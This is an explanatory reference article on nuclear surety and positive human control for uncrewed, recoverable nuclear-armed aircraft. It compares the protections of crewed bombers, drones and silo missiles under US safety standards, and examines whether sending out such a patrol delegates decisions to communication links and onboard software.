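# Nuclear surety and positive human control over uninhabited, recoverable nuclear launch platforms

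## What is an uninhabited, recoverable nuclear launch platform?

An uninhabited, recoverable nuclear launch platform is an aircraft or vessel that carries nuclear weapons with no one aboard and can return with them unused. For example, a drone aircraft might take off with two nuclear bombs, fly to an area of empty ocean and circle there for several days while its controllers sit at a base thousands of kilometres away. If ordered to attack, it flies on to a target and drops a bomb. On almost every flight no order will arrive, and the drone has to return to its runway and land with both bombs still attached and locked.

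*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that uninhabited aircraft have already stayed up for 80 hours. The hard part is putting nuclear weapons on an aircraft with no crew. On today's bombers, the crew travels with the weapons, checks any incoming order, and can refuse, stop or turn back.

"Uninhabited" means only that nobody is aboard. An operator may steer the aircraft by radio, software may fly it, or the two may share control. US military writers mostly call such aircraft "unmanned".

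### Platforms, delivery vehicles and coming back

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish launch platforms from delivery vehicles. A launch platform, such as a submarine, bomber, missile silo or missile-carrying truck, launches or releases a weapon. A delivery vehicle is the bomb, missile or torpedo that carries the warhead to the target, and it is not meant to be recovered. "Recoverable" therefore applies to platforms. It means that the platform can return from a mission with its weapons unused, and that its owners plan on it doing so.

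| System | Role | Is anyone aboard? | Can it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed bomber | Launch platform | Yes | Yes |
| Missile silo | Launch platform | No, the crew sits in a separate control centre | It never leaves |
| Ballistic missile | Delivery vehicle | No | No |
| Cruise missile | Delivery vehicle | No | No |
| Loitering one-way weapon | Delivery vehicle | No | No, though it can wait in the air |
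| Patrolling nuclear-armed drone | Launch platform | No | Yes |

Missiles have always flown without a crew and bombers have long been able to return to base, but only the drone does both. A state normally launches a missile after it has decided to attack, so nobody has to keep control of it for days while the decision is still open. Bombers do go out while the decision is open, but they have a crew aboard.

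Missile silos are hard to classify. Horowitz and colleagues count the launch facility and its control centre together, which lets them describe nuclear launch platforms as historically inhabited, but nobody sits beside the missile. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) requires at least two locations to monitor the critical status of each launch point, and every control point must be able to block action if an unauthorised signal goes out. The system must not contain enough information to generate a launch until an order arrives. The United States therefore already controls some nuclear weapons from a distance. But a silo stays in one known place on home soil, where guards can reach it. A drone over the ocean has neither advantage, and its controllers depend on radio.

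A loitering one-way weapon is the delivery vehicle most like a recoverable drone. Horowitz and colleagues point out that if a delivery vehicle can wait in the air for permission to strike, its launch no longer means that an attack has begun. While it waits, its controllers face some of the same problems as a drone's controllers. But they cannot land it and reuse it, so it is poorly suited to routine peacetime patrols. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo of intercontinental range, is also a delivery vehicle, however long its journey takes.

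### Always and never

According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. Insiders call this the always/never rule.

Accidents, breakdowns and enemies can all defeat either half. *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an order from the Department of Energy, which builds US warheads, defines a term for each kind of attack. "Denial of authorized use" covers any unauthorised act that would stop a weapon from working when its use is authorised. "Deliberate unauthorized use" covers the theft of a weapon, as well as a malicious detonation that the national command has not authorised.

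The "always" and "never" requirements conflict. A lock that opens only to a code sent from outside helps with "never", because a thief or a rogue crew does not have the code, but it weakens "always", because an enemy can disable the weapon by jamming the radio. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied nuclear accidents, judged it effectively impossible to satisfy both requirements, and Horowitz and colleagues repeat his judgment.

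On the "never" side, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the current US policy, uses "prevent" to mean minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not happen. On the "always" side, US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, uses a measured probability. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, quotes its definition as the chance that crews receive a valid order and do everything necessary to commit the weapon. Without a crew, that probability depends on a radio link, software and distant operators.

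No weapon obeys the always/never rule perfectly, so the fair test of a nuclear-armed drone is to compare it with a crewed bomber, separately on "always" and on "never". A designer can improve any drone's record on "never" by programming it to abort and return to base at the slightest doubt, but this will worsen its record on "always".

### From an order to a detonation

Seven steps lead from a leader's decision to a nuclear explosion: decide, transmit, authenticate, unlock, arm, release and fuze. On a US bomber, the crew takes part in four of them, from authenticating to releasing.

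Under Department of Defense policy, only the President can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons. The order then goes to the forces as a coded transmission called an emergency action message, which carries an authorisation code that the bomber does not already have. The Department describes a pre-arming circuit in strategic bombers that will not work without such a code from outside.

Aboard the aircraft, the crew first authenticates the message by checking that it is genuine and that it grants permission to use a weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (2024) prohibit any crew from expending a nuclear weapon, in peace or in war, without a valid, authenticated order. Commanders may depart from many of the rules in an emergency, but not from this one.

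The next step is unlocking. Many US bombs carry a permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. The U.S. Air Force requires this kind of control to block any attempt at the later steps until authorisation arrives through the command system, and to let the crew relock the weapon at any time before release.

Arming happens in two stages. The crew carries out the first, which the US military calls prearming and which sets the weapon up so that its release will start the sequence leading to a detonation. The Air Force requires the prearming signal to originate from human intent. The Department of Defense requires a human to enter the signal that expresses this intent and forbids storing it in the weapon's own memory. On a B-2 bomber, the pilot and the mission commander each have a consent panel with one switch for prearming and one for unlocking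 the release system. Both switches stay off under a cover, wired and sealed, until the crew has authority to prepare the weapons. In aircraft with more than one crew member, the design must keep these controls physically apart and require a separate action from each person. If anyone withdraws consent, prearming pauses and release becomes impossible until that person consents again.

Release requires two commands of its own. A mechanical lock holds the bomb to the aircraft even if the release mechanism pushes with its full force, and opening that lock takes two separate human actions. A release command can drop the bomb only after the lock is open. If the aircraft can drop several nuclear weapons, a human must signal intent again for each target.

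After that, sensors confirm that the weapon has left the aircraft and is moving as a falling bomb or flying missile should. The weapon then finishes arming, and the fuze sets it off at the chosen point. A guided missile must block its own nuclear explosion if it cannot confirm that it is heading for an authorised target. No person takes part in these last steps, so they would be the same for a crewed bomber and a drone.

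Crewed and uninhabited aircraft differ most when the steps toward release have to be reversed. The Air Force requires designers to make unlocking and prearming reversible until the moment of release, and it relies on the crew to reverse them. Where the cockpit has a PAL control, the crew relocks the weapons as soon as practical after a recall message, and also after a strike if any weapons remain aboard. If the crew expects to lose the aircraft during a strike mission, it makes the weapons safe and, where the aircraft and the time allow, locks and disables them. A drone has no crew aboard, so somebody on the ground has to do this work over the communications link, or software has to do it without a command.

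### Surety and positive human control

Authors on this subject use the terms "nuclear surety" and "positive human control" inconsistently. Horowitz and colleagues write of "nuclear surety, or positive human control", as if they were the same, but in US policy surety is the broader idea. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the US nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of surety, and for its own purposes treats it as safety, security and control together. The Department of Energy similarly lists safety, security and use control. The Department of Defense's current policy also counts any loss of a weapon's effectiveness as a failure of surety, so surety includes the "always" half of the rule as well.

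Positive human control is narrower. It means that a weapon can be used only after authorised people give an affirmative, authenticated order, and that they can also withhold the order or stop its execution. Authors use the term differently, however. Hayes uses "positive control" to mean the assurance that an order will get through and that crews will carry it out.

Three mishaps show why the distinction is worth keeping. In the first, a crewed bomber catches fire on the runway with its weapons loaded. People still control whether the weapons are used, but safety now depends on how the warheads behave in a fire. In the second, a drone receives a valid order and then loses radio contact, and an hour later the leaders agree to a ceasefire. The weapon works as designed and the right people gave the order, but nobody can call it off, so positive human control has failed. In the third, a drone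 strays before any order arrives and comes down on a foreign beach. Its bombs are locked and may stay unusable, but security has failed, and so has physical control, which the Department of Defense includes in its definition of control. A state could claim that the first half of the always/never rule held in one of these cases and the second half in another, and still face a disaster.

### How things stand

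No state is publicly known to field an uninhabited, recoverable platform with nuclear weapons. The latest addition to the world's nuclear air forces, China's H-6N bomber, has a crew. IBTimes UK's *China Joins the Nuclear Triad Club* (2026) reported in September on new footage of the H-6N carrying the nuclear-capable JL-1 missile. Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from such reports, particularly about tests and prototypes.

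The idea dates back to at least the 1960s, when the US Navy sent to sea a small drone helicopter that could carry a nuclear depth charge. Horowitz and colleagues recount that in 2012 a Russian air force general spoke of an uninhabited nuclear bomber in the 2040s. They also note that the new American B-21 bomber will be nuclear-capable and reportedly able to fly with or without a crew, although they thought it very unlikely that the US Air Force would fly it without a crew while it carried nuclear weapons.

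Specialists express concern about control of such platforms in stronger and weaker forms. Horowitz (2020) listed "Cannot maintain positive human control" among the theoretical downsides in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, slides for a US Strategic Command academic programme. The 2019 paper makes the weaker claim that encrypted links and automatic return "cannot always guarantee effective control", and that a patrol without a crew in effect leaves part of the decision to those links and to onboard automation. The stronger claim would rule the platform out, whereas the weaker one could also be true of a crewed bomber and allows that better locks, links and software could bring control closer to what a crew provides. It remains open how much of that control these substitutes can supply, and what happens to the weapons when they fail.

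## How does nuclear surety work, and which parts of it need people on board?

Most of the protection against an accidental nuclear explosion is built into the weapon and works with nobody nearby. Protection against misuse, aircraft faults and theft depends far more on people, and on a bomber the crew provides much of it.

### The four standards

The US military measures every nuclear weapon system against four surety standards. In their long-standing form, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) sets out, there must be positive measures to:

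1. keep a weapon from producing a nuclear yield if it is in an accident or incident, or if someone jettisons it;
2. stop anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon without a war order or a direction from competent authority;
3. stop the same steps from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions and in any credible accident;
4. ensure adequate security, as a separate security directive defines it.

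A "positive measure" can be a design feature, a safeguard or a procedure. The threshold for a "nuclear yield" is the energy of four pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT. A crash that set off a bomb's conventional explosive and scattered plutonium over a village would not violate the accident standard if the nuclear reaction stayed below that threshold.

In December 2024 the Department of Defense reissued the standards. Its announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, quotes a senior official, Deborah Rosenblum, as saying that they had not substantively changed since 1960. The public record supports this at least as far back as 1994, when the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* listed the same four standards in nearly the same words.

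Only the security standard has new wording. The Department of Defense now requires measures to prevent unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorised prearming, arming, launch or release. The old text referred to another directive instead of naming these outcomes. "Digital means" covers any route into the system's hardware, firmware, software or interfaces. But the glossary still defines unauthorised access as close physical proximity to a weapon, so remote hacking seems to fall under "unauthorised actions".

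The rest of the reissue is mostly about managing risk. The armed services must now submit risk assessments that cover cybersecurity, suppliers and disruptive technologies, and these feed into annual reports to the President or Congress. Pentagon testers must independently assess each new system's cybersecurity. The National Security Agency, which already supplied security products for these systems, must also help track weaknesses in their software and hardware.

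The 2013 directive described a framework for keeping "absolute control" of nuclear weapons at all times. The 2024 instruction defines control as including measures to ensure that physical control is "maintained or restored". The newer wording allows for an interruption, which matters for a platform that might lose contact, although nothing suggests that the drafters had drones in mind.

The new security standard does not take effect until the Department and the services have revised their manuals. The Air Force design and software manuals of 2020, amended in 2022 and 2023, still use the old wording. For a crewed bomber, the digital clause mainly concerns software, suppliers and messages, but for a drone it also covers the radio link that controllers use to command the aircraft.

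### Protection inside the weapon

The Department of Defense separates safety engineering, which studies how things fail, from reliability engineering, which studies what must work. It requires a weapon to stay safe in an accident "with or without human intervention", so designers rely mostly on passive features.

Engineers begin by enclosing the parts essential to a detonation in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity, such as lightning. The space inside is called the exclusion region. Legitimate signals enter through switches in the barrier called strong links, which work like combination locks. Each strong link operates only on one pattern of long and short electrical pulses, called its unique signal, and a wrong pattern makes it lock in the safe position. Engineers choose patterns that lightning and static electricity are extremely unlikely to produce.

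Modern requirements call for two independent strong links in each firing set. One opens when it receives the intent signal that a person enters at prearming, and the other opens when it receives a signal from sensors that detect the weapon's flight. A flaw that defeats one should leave the other working.

A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier, so the weapon also contains weak links. A weak link is a part the weapon needs in order to work, such as a capacitor or transformer, that fails permanently under less heat or force than a strong link can withstand. Designers put the two close together so that they are exposed to the same fire. The weak link should then fail before the barrier does, leaving the weapon inoperable.

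The conventional explosive needs a separate precaution. An implosion weapon produces its full yield only if the explosive around its core goes off very evenly, and a bullet or a crash is more likely to set it off at a single point. In a one-point-safe weapon, such an explosion has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

The Department of Defense sets similar limits for the weapon as a whole. *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023), which amends the U.S. Air Force's design manual for nuclear weapon systems, comes with further limits for the aircraft.

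| Event to prevent | Highest allowed probability |
|---|---|
| Premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions, before the enabling and arming signals | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| Premature nuclear detonation in an accident, before the enabling signals | 1 in a million per accident |
| Aircraft sends the prearming signal by mistake | 1 in a million per aircraft lifetime |
| Aircraft drops a weapon while the release system is locked | 1 in a million per weapon position, over the system's lifetime |
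| Aircraft drops a weapon while the release system is unlocked | 1 in 1,000 per unlocking |
| Arming system fails after prearming but before release | 1 in 10,000 per prearmed weapon |

These are design limits, and engineers show by calculation that a system meets them. The aircraft limits cover faults and failures in normal conditions, but not sabotage or a bomb that comes loose because the aircraft has broken up. They also become much looser once someone has unlocked or prearmed a weapon. A drone on patrol would therefore need to keep its bombs locked and unprearmed until an order came.

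Some warheads have two further protections. Insensitive high explosive is very hard to set off by accident, and a fire-resistant pit contains molten plutonium long enough for firefighters to put out a fuel fire. Both reduce the chance of scattering plutonium. But insensitive explosive is heavier and bulkier than ordinary explosive, so designers cannot fit it into every weapon. A state that expected its drones to crash more often than its bombers would have good reason to arm the drones only with warheads that have both protections.

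### Coded locks and their limits

A permissive action link (PAL) protects against unauthorized use more than against accidents. When the Air Force calculates the safety of an aircraft system, it assumes the PAL is already open, and the design must still meet the safety limits. A PAL makes a patrol more secure, but it cannot make up for a weak release lock or a faulty prearming circuit.

A PAL also protects a weapon only while locked, and on a drone someone or something has to send the command to relock it. A PAL does not prevent theft either, and a thief who takes a locked bomb has its nuclear material and time to work on it. The Department of Defense defines use control, the family of measures that includes PALs, as measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. The lock may only delay a thief long enough for troops to recover the weapon.

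Some weapons have two other devices for such an emergency. Command disable lets a person make a warhead unusable, without an explosion, by disabling essential parts. An active protection system does something similar when it senses someone trying to reach the critical components. It needs no human action, so it would work just as well on a drone. But no single use-control feature, including these two, is on every US weapon.

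### The people around the weapon

The two-person concept is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act" (*USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, 2013). Each person must know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong. The U.S. Air Force marks out "no-lone zones" around weapons, and the guard who controls entry to a zone cannot count as the partner of someone inside it. Two people who both hold only interim reliability certification cannot form a team. People with access to secret information about how someone might bypass a weapon's protections cannot join any team that could give them access to a weapon.

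The armed forces screen everyone who works with the weapons. Before giving someone such a job, officials run a security investigation, check the person's health, personnel file and qualifications, and interview them. They keep evaluating people in these jobs and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard.

Custody is the responsibility for controlling a weapon's movement and access to it. On the ground it involves fences, sensors and armed troops with orders to deny unauthorised access and, if that fails, to regain control immediately. In flight, the crew are the only custodians within reach of the weapon.

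Under US safety rules for strategic bombers, these measures depend closely on the crew. The rules cover the B-2A, which carries several types of bomb, and the B-52H, which carries nuclear cruise missiles. The US Air Force requires at least two qualified crew members to start or run the engines of a loaded bomber, and at least two in the aircraft while it taxis. Two qualified people must sit in the cockpit even when a vehicle tows the aircraft.

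The rules distinguish two flight configurations. In a non-strike configuration, used only to move weapons from one place to another, any PAL must stay locked and the consent switches sealed. On a B-52H with cruise missiles, the crew must also disconnect the coded switch that enables the missiles and fix its connector to a storage socket. A bomber may fly in a strike configuration only when the proper authority directs it, when it must take off to survive an imminent attack, or as part of an authorised deployment or dispersal. In both configurations, planners must route the aircraft away from populated areas as far as possible.

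A drone patrol that kept weapons ready for use would be closer to a strike configuration. Planners could still choose a safe route, and ground crews could still seal switches before take-off. A drone could not meet the requirement for two crew members in the aircraft during taxiing, but the current rules apply only to the two named bombers. The Air Force would have to write new rules for a drone and submit them to the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, who approves all such rules.

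### Certifying the aircraft and its software

An aircraft needs nuclear certification before it may carry nuclear weapons. To certify the design, officials check that the aircraft and weapon are compatible, evaluate the safety of the design, approve the safety rules, and approve the technical instructions. The command that will fly the aircraft must then qualify and screen its people, train them in surety, and pass an initial inspection.

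The Air Force Safety Center's safety evaluation covers only the design. The Center does not have to check that manufacturers built every component to the approved specification. If a design fails a criterion, the programme must obtain a formal deviation, which requires a strategic and compelling reason.

The design manual's chapters on general design, combat aircraft and air-launched weapons have no criteria for an aircraft without a crew, so the Safety Center would have to decide which of the existing criteria apply. A drone could meet many of them as they stand, including the probability limits and the requirement that the mechanical lock on each bomb return to the locked position if its power fails. Others refer to an "aircrew". For example, the aircraft must alert the aircrew if a weapon unlocks or prearms without a command, and must confirm to them that a released weapon has fully separated.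 A drone could meet these only if the Air Force accepted people on the ground as the aircrew.

Two-person consent is harder to classify. The manual requires separate controls, worked by separate crew members, in "multi-crew aircraft", and a drone arguably is not one. It also lets a single person give consent in a multi-crew aircraft if ground staff set up a bypass before the flight. US practice therefore does not always require two people in the cockpit, but every version of consent in the manual assumes at least one person there.

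The Air Force has also become slightly more open to automatic release. Its 1994 manual required crew input before each release on a target, or each series of releases on a target complex, to rule out the automated delivery of many weapons after a single consent. The current manual still requires a human signal for each target, but if the person gives it after the aircraft reaches a set point or region, the signal may be "latched", meaning it stays in force without further action. Nuclear consent must still be present at the moment of release. On a bomber, that depends on the position of cockpit switches, while designers of a drone would have to decide whether consent lasts only as long as the radio signal or stays stored aboard after the signal ends.

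The U.S. Air Force has a separate manual for software, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), which applies to any program that handles data used to target, authorise, prearm, arm, release, monitor or make safe a nuclear weapon. On a drone, that would include software in the ground station, on the onboard computers and for managing the link. Programs that only exchange data with such software need regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The flight software might fall into that group.

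Every critical signal must begin with a person's action. The Air Force warns designers against a system that prearms a weapon automatically unless an operator intervenes, which rules out prearming by default when radio contact is lost. A person must be able to withdraw consent with a single action. The software must cancel its earlier commands when consent is withdrawn or when it encounters an unrecoverable failure. Commands that make a weapon safe take priority over all other messages. A receiver must authenticate the sender of any critical signal that arrives over the air.

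The software needs two distinct human confirmations before the final, irreversible command to release. It may then issue that command automatically if people have already completed certain earlier steps, such as authorisation and prearming. The current criteria would therefore prevent a drone from starting that sequence, but not from dropping a bomb by itself after people on the ground had authorised and prearmed it.

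The coding rules require developers to write new software in Ada, C or C++, and the program must occupy the same places in memory every time it runs. Software that cancels commands or makes weapons safe must run its steps in a predictable order. No component that affects a critical signal may contain a general-purpose computer. The Air Force can apply these rules far more easily to a compact weapons controller than to all the systems that fly an aircraft, so a designer would want to keep the two well apart.

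These criteria may already have changed. According to the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), experts met in June 2025 to rewrite the software manual, and the Center expected to publish the new version that year.

### The four standards with no crew

The table shows where each protection sits on a crewed bomber and where it could go on a drone.

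| Protection | On a crewed bomber | On a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Strong links, weak links, one-point safety | In the weapon | Unchanged |
| Active protection system, where fitted | In the weapon | Unchanged |
| Mechanical lock on the bomb | In the aircraft | Unchanged |
| Authenticating the order | Crew | Ground station |
| Consent to prearm and release | Crew, at cockpit controls | Two people at separate ground controls, through the link |
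| Responding to alarms about the weapon | Crew | Ground station while the link works, otherwise software |
| Command disable before a crash | Crew | Ground station while the link works |
| Disconnecting or isolating faulty equipment by hand | Crew | No evident substitute |

The accident standard depends least on a crew. Strong and weak links work the same way in a crashed drone as in a crashed bomber. But the limit of one in a million applies to each weapon in each accident, so the total risk grows with the number of crashes. If a fleet had 100 crashes over its life, each with two bombs aboard, the limit would allow a combined chance of about 1 in 5,000 of a nuclear detonation, compared with about 1 in 50,000 if it had ten.

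A drone would also have no crew aboard to jettison or disable its weapons before a crash. Losing the ability to jettison weapons might matter little, since the Air Force has been removing the equipment that lets a B-52H drop the pylons that hold its missiles. Losing command disable is more serious, because a person has to start it and a drone in trouble may well have lost its communications link. A designer could let software disable the bombs without a human command, but an enemy who learned how to trigger that software could disarm the whole fleet.

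The standard on deliberate use can largely be met from the ground. The authorisation code already comes from outside the bomber. A ground station could put its two operators in separate rooms or separate cities, which is impossible in a cockpit. For silo missiles, the 1994 manual told designers to encrypt commands and use cryptography to authenticate the returning status reports where they could not physically guard the connection to the launch site.

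Prearming is harder on a drone because the information that makes up the unique signal must stay physically out of reach of the equipment that generates the signal until someone needs it. The 1994 manual preferred that a crew member plug in a memory device at the right moment. A drone has no crew, so the information would have to arrive by radio. A bomber receives its order over the link, but the human signal of intent starts a metre or two from the equipment that uses it. Both would reach a drone by radio, so an enemy who broke into the link would be attacking two protections at once. Separate radios, keys and operators could reduce that risk.

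The crew's absence matters most for the standard on inadvertent acts. Much of the protection is automatic. If the main power fails, a backup supply must let the system make the weapon safe and lock the release mechanism. Software must also return to a safe state when it detects a fault it cannot correct. But the Air Force also wants the crew to know if a weapon unlocks without a command, or if the aircraft can no longer tell whether a weapon is safe. Software must report such faults before they can cause irreversible harm. If a drone lost its link, it could record the report but not deliver it while the link was down.

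People aboard can also improvise. The public bomber rules have no procedure for tearing out a faulty unit in flight; the closest measures are command disable and the disconnected switch on the B-52H. But a crew that sees a false reading can compare it with a sealed switch or another instrument, try a second control, or cut power to a circuit. Engineers could reproduce one known remedy by giving a drone an independent cut-off that removes power from its weapons. The cut-off would not help with a fault they had not foreseen, or one that disabled the cut-off too.

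To meet the security standard at the base, troops can guard a drone exactly as they guard a bomber. In flight, intruders are unlikely to board either aircraft, and the danger is digital access, which the 2024 wording added to the standard. A bomber's crew can ignore a suspicious instruction and fly home, but a drone has only its software to recognise a forged command, using a test that someone has to write in advance. If the aircraft comes down away from its base, a surviving bomber crew may be able to secure the weapons or report where they are, while securing a drone's weapons would depend on distant troops from the start.

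### Are crews themselves a danger?

A sceptic could reply that this comparison makes the crew look more reliable than they are. Pilots misread instruments and get tired. They might disobey an order, defect with the aircraft, or give in to threats against their families. Taking them off the aircraft removes these dangers from the cockpit.

Nuclear weapon designers have long treated people as a safety and security risk. Under the 1994 manual, they were to minimise the number of points at which human actions could reduce safety or security, and to depend as little as possible on administrative procedures. The current design manual requires that no two independent human errors or unauthorised acts can authorise, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon. Sealed switches and codes withheld until an order arrives also guard against crew members who might be careless or disloyal.

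Removing the crew adds less protection than it seems to. Where a PAL requires a code from outside the bomber, two disloyal pilots cannot simply decide to use its weapons, so switching to a drone does little more to prevent unauthorized use. The gain is larger against defection, because a PAL does not stop a crew from flying the bombs to another country. Ground operators are also easier to guard, supervise and relieve when they are tired, and nobody can take them hostage by forcing down the aircraft.

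But a drone still needs operators, technicians who maintain the link, and programmers whose mistakes could affect every aircraft in the fleet at once. The two-person concept works only if each person can notice the other's error. Two operators looking at the same false display may agree and both be wrong. Two pilots can also share a mistake, but they can check their displays against the aircraft they are sitting in. A state could give its operators separate sensors and separately written software, at considerable cost, but there would still be nobody beside the weapon when the link failed.

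## What does a patrol with no one aboard delegate?

A state's leaders can send out a nuclear-armed drone and keep sole authority to order an attack. But machines fly the drone and safeguard its bombs, and if the radio link fails after the leaders order an attack, there may be no one who can call it off. Horowitz and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2019, which is easiest to judge one premise at a time.

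### The argument about patrols

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A recoverable platform can go on patrol, and a missile cannot.
2. A state launches a missile after it has decided to attack, but a patrol leaves while that decision is still open.
3. If the platform is uninhabited, nobody aboard has physical control of its weapons.
4. Once it has left, the leaders' control therefore depends on the communications link and the onboard automation.
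5. So by sending it out, the leaders have "effectively delegated the decision to start nuclear war" to some combination of the two.

The conclusion depends on the second premise, which the paper does not state outright. During a three-day patrol, a crisis may ease or worsen and leaders may change their minds. Any fault in the link or software during those days happens before anyone has decided whether to go to war.

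"Physical control" in the third premise means that a person can reach the equipment. Horowitz and colleagues have in mind someone who could disable the aircraft or cut off a critical system by hand, even after an attacker had broken into its software. They point out that cutting a drone's communications would block some routes for hackers but not all, and would leave its owners unable to recall it.

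The last step is weak because leaders can depend on a link to carry out their decision without letting the link make it. *Drone Proliferation* (2017), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier version of the argument. It described such patrols as placing "an enormous amount of trust" in the aircraft's autonomy and communications links. This avoids the problem because a state can trust a machine with a task without giving it the right to decide, as it does with every missile's guidance system.

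Velez-Green argued in 2016 that nuclear bombers must keep their crews. CNAS's *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016) introduces his article, which favours automation for many jobs but not this one. He was particularly worried about Russia. That July, unnamed officials had told the news organisation Pravda that a planned hypersonic nuclear bomber would have an uninhabited variant, though the report was unconfirmed. The 2019 paper cites his article when it warns that a malfunction, or surroundings the designers had not anticipated, could send a drone out of control and start an accidental escalation. This could happen even if the drone had no authority to attack.

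A senior US defence official, unnamed in Popular Science's *What's So Scary About A Nuclear-Armed Drone?*, gave a simpler reason for keeping pilots. He said that aircraft with pilots aboard land where the pilots want them to.

### Authority, ability and the power to stop

A leader who keeps the code can answer the charge of delegation by arguing that the software cannot order a nuclear attack, whatever it does, because the bombs will not arm without the code and the drone does not have it.

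This reply is right about authority, as long as the lock works and nobody has stored a copy of the code aboard. But authority is only one part of control over a weapon:

- Authority is the right to order the weapon's use.
- Ability is the physical means of carrying out the order, from flying to the target to unlocking and dropping the bomb.
- The power to stop is the means of halting an attack, or turning the aircraft back, before the bomb falls.

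A leader can hold all the authority and still be unable to stop the platform for some hours. Who or what holds the authority and the power to stop depends on whether the link works and whether an order has gone out. The table assumes that only the leaders hold the code.

| Condition | Authority | Ability to attack | Power to stop or turn back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link working, no order | Leaders | Nobody, until the code arrives | Controllers, through the link |
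| Link working, order given | Leaders | Operators and onboard software together | Leaders and operators, through the link |
| Link lost, no order | Leaders, who cannot use it | Nobody | Onboard software only |
| Link lost, order given | Leaders, who have already used it | Onboard software, if the operators' consent stays in force | Onboard software only |

While the link works, people keep most of the control. Before an order, the software flies the aircraft under supervision and the bombs stay locked. After an order, the operators authenticate it and give their consent. If the leaders agree to a ceasefire an hour later, the operators can turn the aircraft around, which is impossible with a ballistic missile in flight. The operators on the ground can also refuse to carry out an order, as a bomber crew can, so having no crew aboard does not by itself remove the possibility of human refusal.

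The code protects most when the link fails before any order, because the drone then cannot attack. But the leaders also cannot order an attack, which is a failure on the "always" side, and software alone controls where the drone goes. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) lists loitering and returning home "without human engagement" among the features of a fully autonomous nuclear weapon system. A drone could therefore have some of those features even if people chose every target and held every code.

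The 2019 argument fits best when the link is lost after an order. The code has already arrived, so it no longer protects anything. If the operators' consent stays in force after the signal ends, the drone can go on to its target and nobody can stop it. If consent lapses, the drone aborts an attack that its leaders ordered and may still want. Either way, the outcome depends on a rule that engineers wrote before the flight, without knowing why the link would fail or what would be happening in the war.

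A crewed bomber has a version of the same problem, so the difference between the two aircraft in this condition is real but smaller than it first appears. A crew that receives a valid order and then loses its radio will not hear about the ceasefire, and may well carry on to the target. Having a crew does not give the leaders back their power to stop the attack, but it does keep people aboard who can stop it. The crew might abort because the navigation is plainly wrong or a weapon is behaving oddly, or it might pick up a recall on another radio.

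Hruby and Miller report that the nuclear policy experts Jessica Cox and Heather Williams have suggested banning or limiting fully autonomous nuclear-armed systems that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. Operators could recall or redirect a patrolling drone only while its communications link worked.

### Starting a war with the bombs still locked

The code also does not control where the drone flies. Suppose that during a crisis a drone loses its link and a navigation fault sends it towards an enemy's coast. The enemy's radar operators see a nuclear bomber coming and cannot tell that its bombs are locked. They might shoot it down, or mistake it for the start of an attack and prepare to retaliate.

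The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025) describes escalation as accidental when it results from mistaken or unauthorised actions. Escalation caused by the stray drone would qualify, although no nuclear weapon had come close to detonating. Hruby and Miller add that when a weapon system can loiter and manoeuvre, an adversary cannot predict what an attack would look like and may be more likely to assume the worst.

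Crewed bombers also stray, but a crew can notice a coastline where there should be open sea, answer a radio call or follow an interceptor's signals. Software could do some of this if its designers planned for it, and a drone that had lost one radio might still answer on another. Without such measures, a drone with no authority to use its bombs could still do something that leads to a nuclear war. On this reading, the conclusion of Horowitz and colleagues is easier to defend, because the drone can force a decision on both governments even though it is never given the decision to attack.

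### The comparison with silo missiles

In 2011 General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former commander of US nuclear forces, questioned whether the next bomber needed a crew. "Nobody has shown me anything that requires a person in the airplane," he told reporters, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he meant the nuclear mission as well. *America's Next Stealth Bomber* (Hasik and Rizzo, 2015) recounts his further remark that ballistic missiles have no crew either, yet the United States trusts them to deliver nuclear weapons. Cartwright was arguing largely about cost, and Time reported that he wanted a bomber cheap enough to buy in the hundreds, but his remark about missiles does not depend on the bomber's price.

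The question is also harder to answer than Horowitz and colleagues suggest in their 2019 paper. They compare a drone on patrol with a missile and point out that only the drone can go out before the decision to strike. A missile still in its silo is a better comparison, because it also waits while the decision is open, for years instead of days, with nobody beside it. When the order comes, people several kilometres away launch it by remote command.

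A squadron of US Minuteman III missiles has 50 silos and five underground launch control centres. Two officers staff each centre. Each crew looks after ten missiles day to day but can monitor and command all 50. Both officers in a centre must turn their switches together to send the missiles one launch "vote". A launch normally takes votes from two centres, so four officers have to act. The other crews can send a command that blocks a launch they believe is unauthorised.

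If an attack destroys the control centres or cuts their cables, missile officers aboard a US Navy E-6B aircraft can launch the missiles by radio, using the airborne launch control system. The United States is therefore already prepared to launch nuclear weapons over a radio link with nobody at the launch site.

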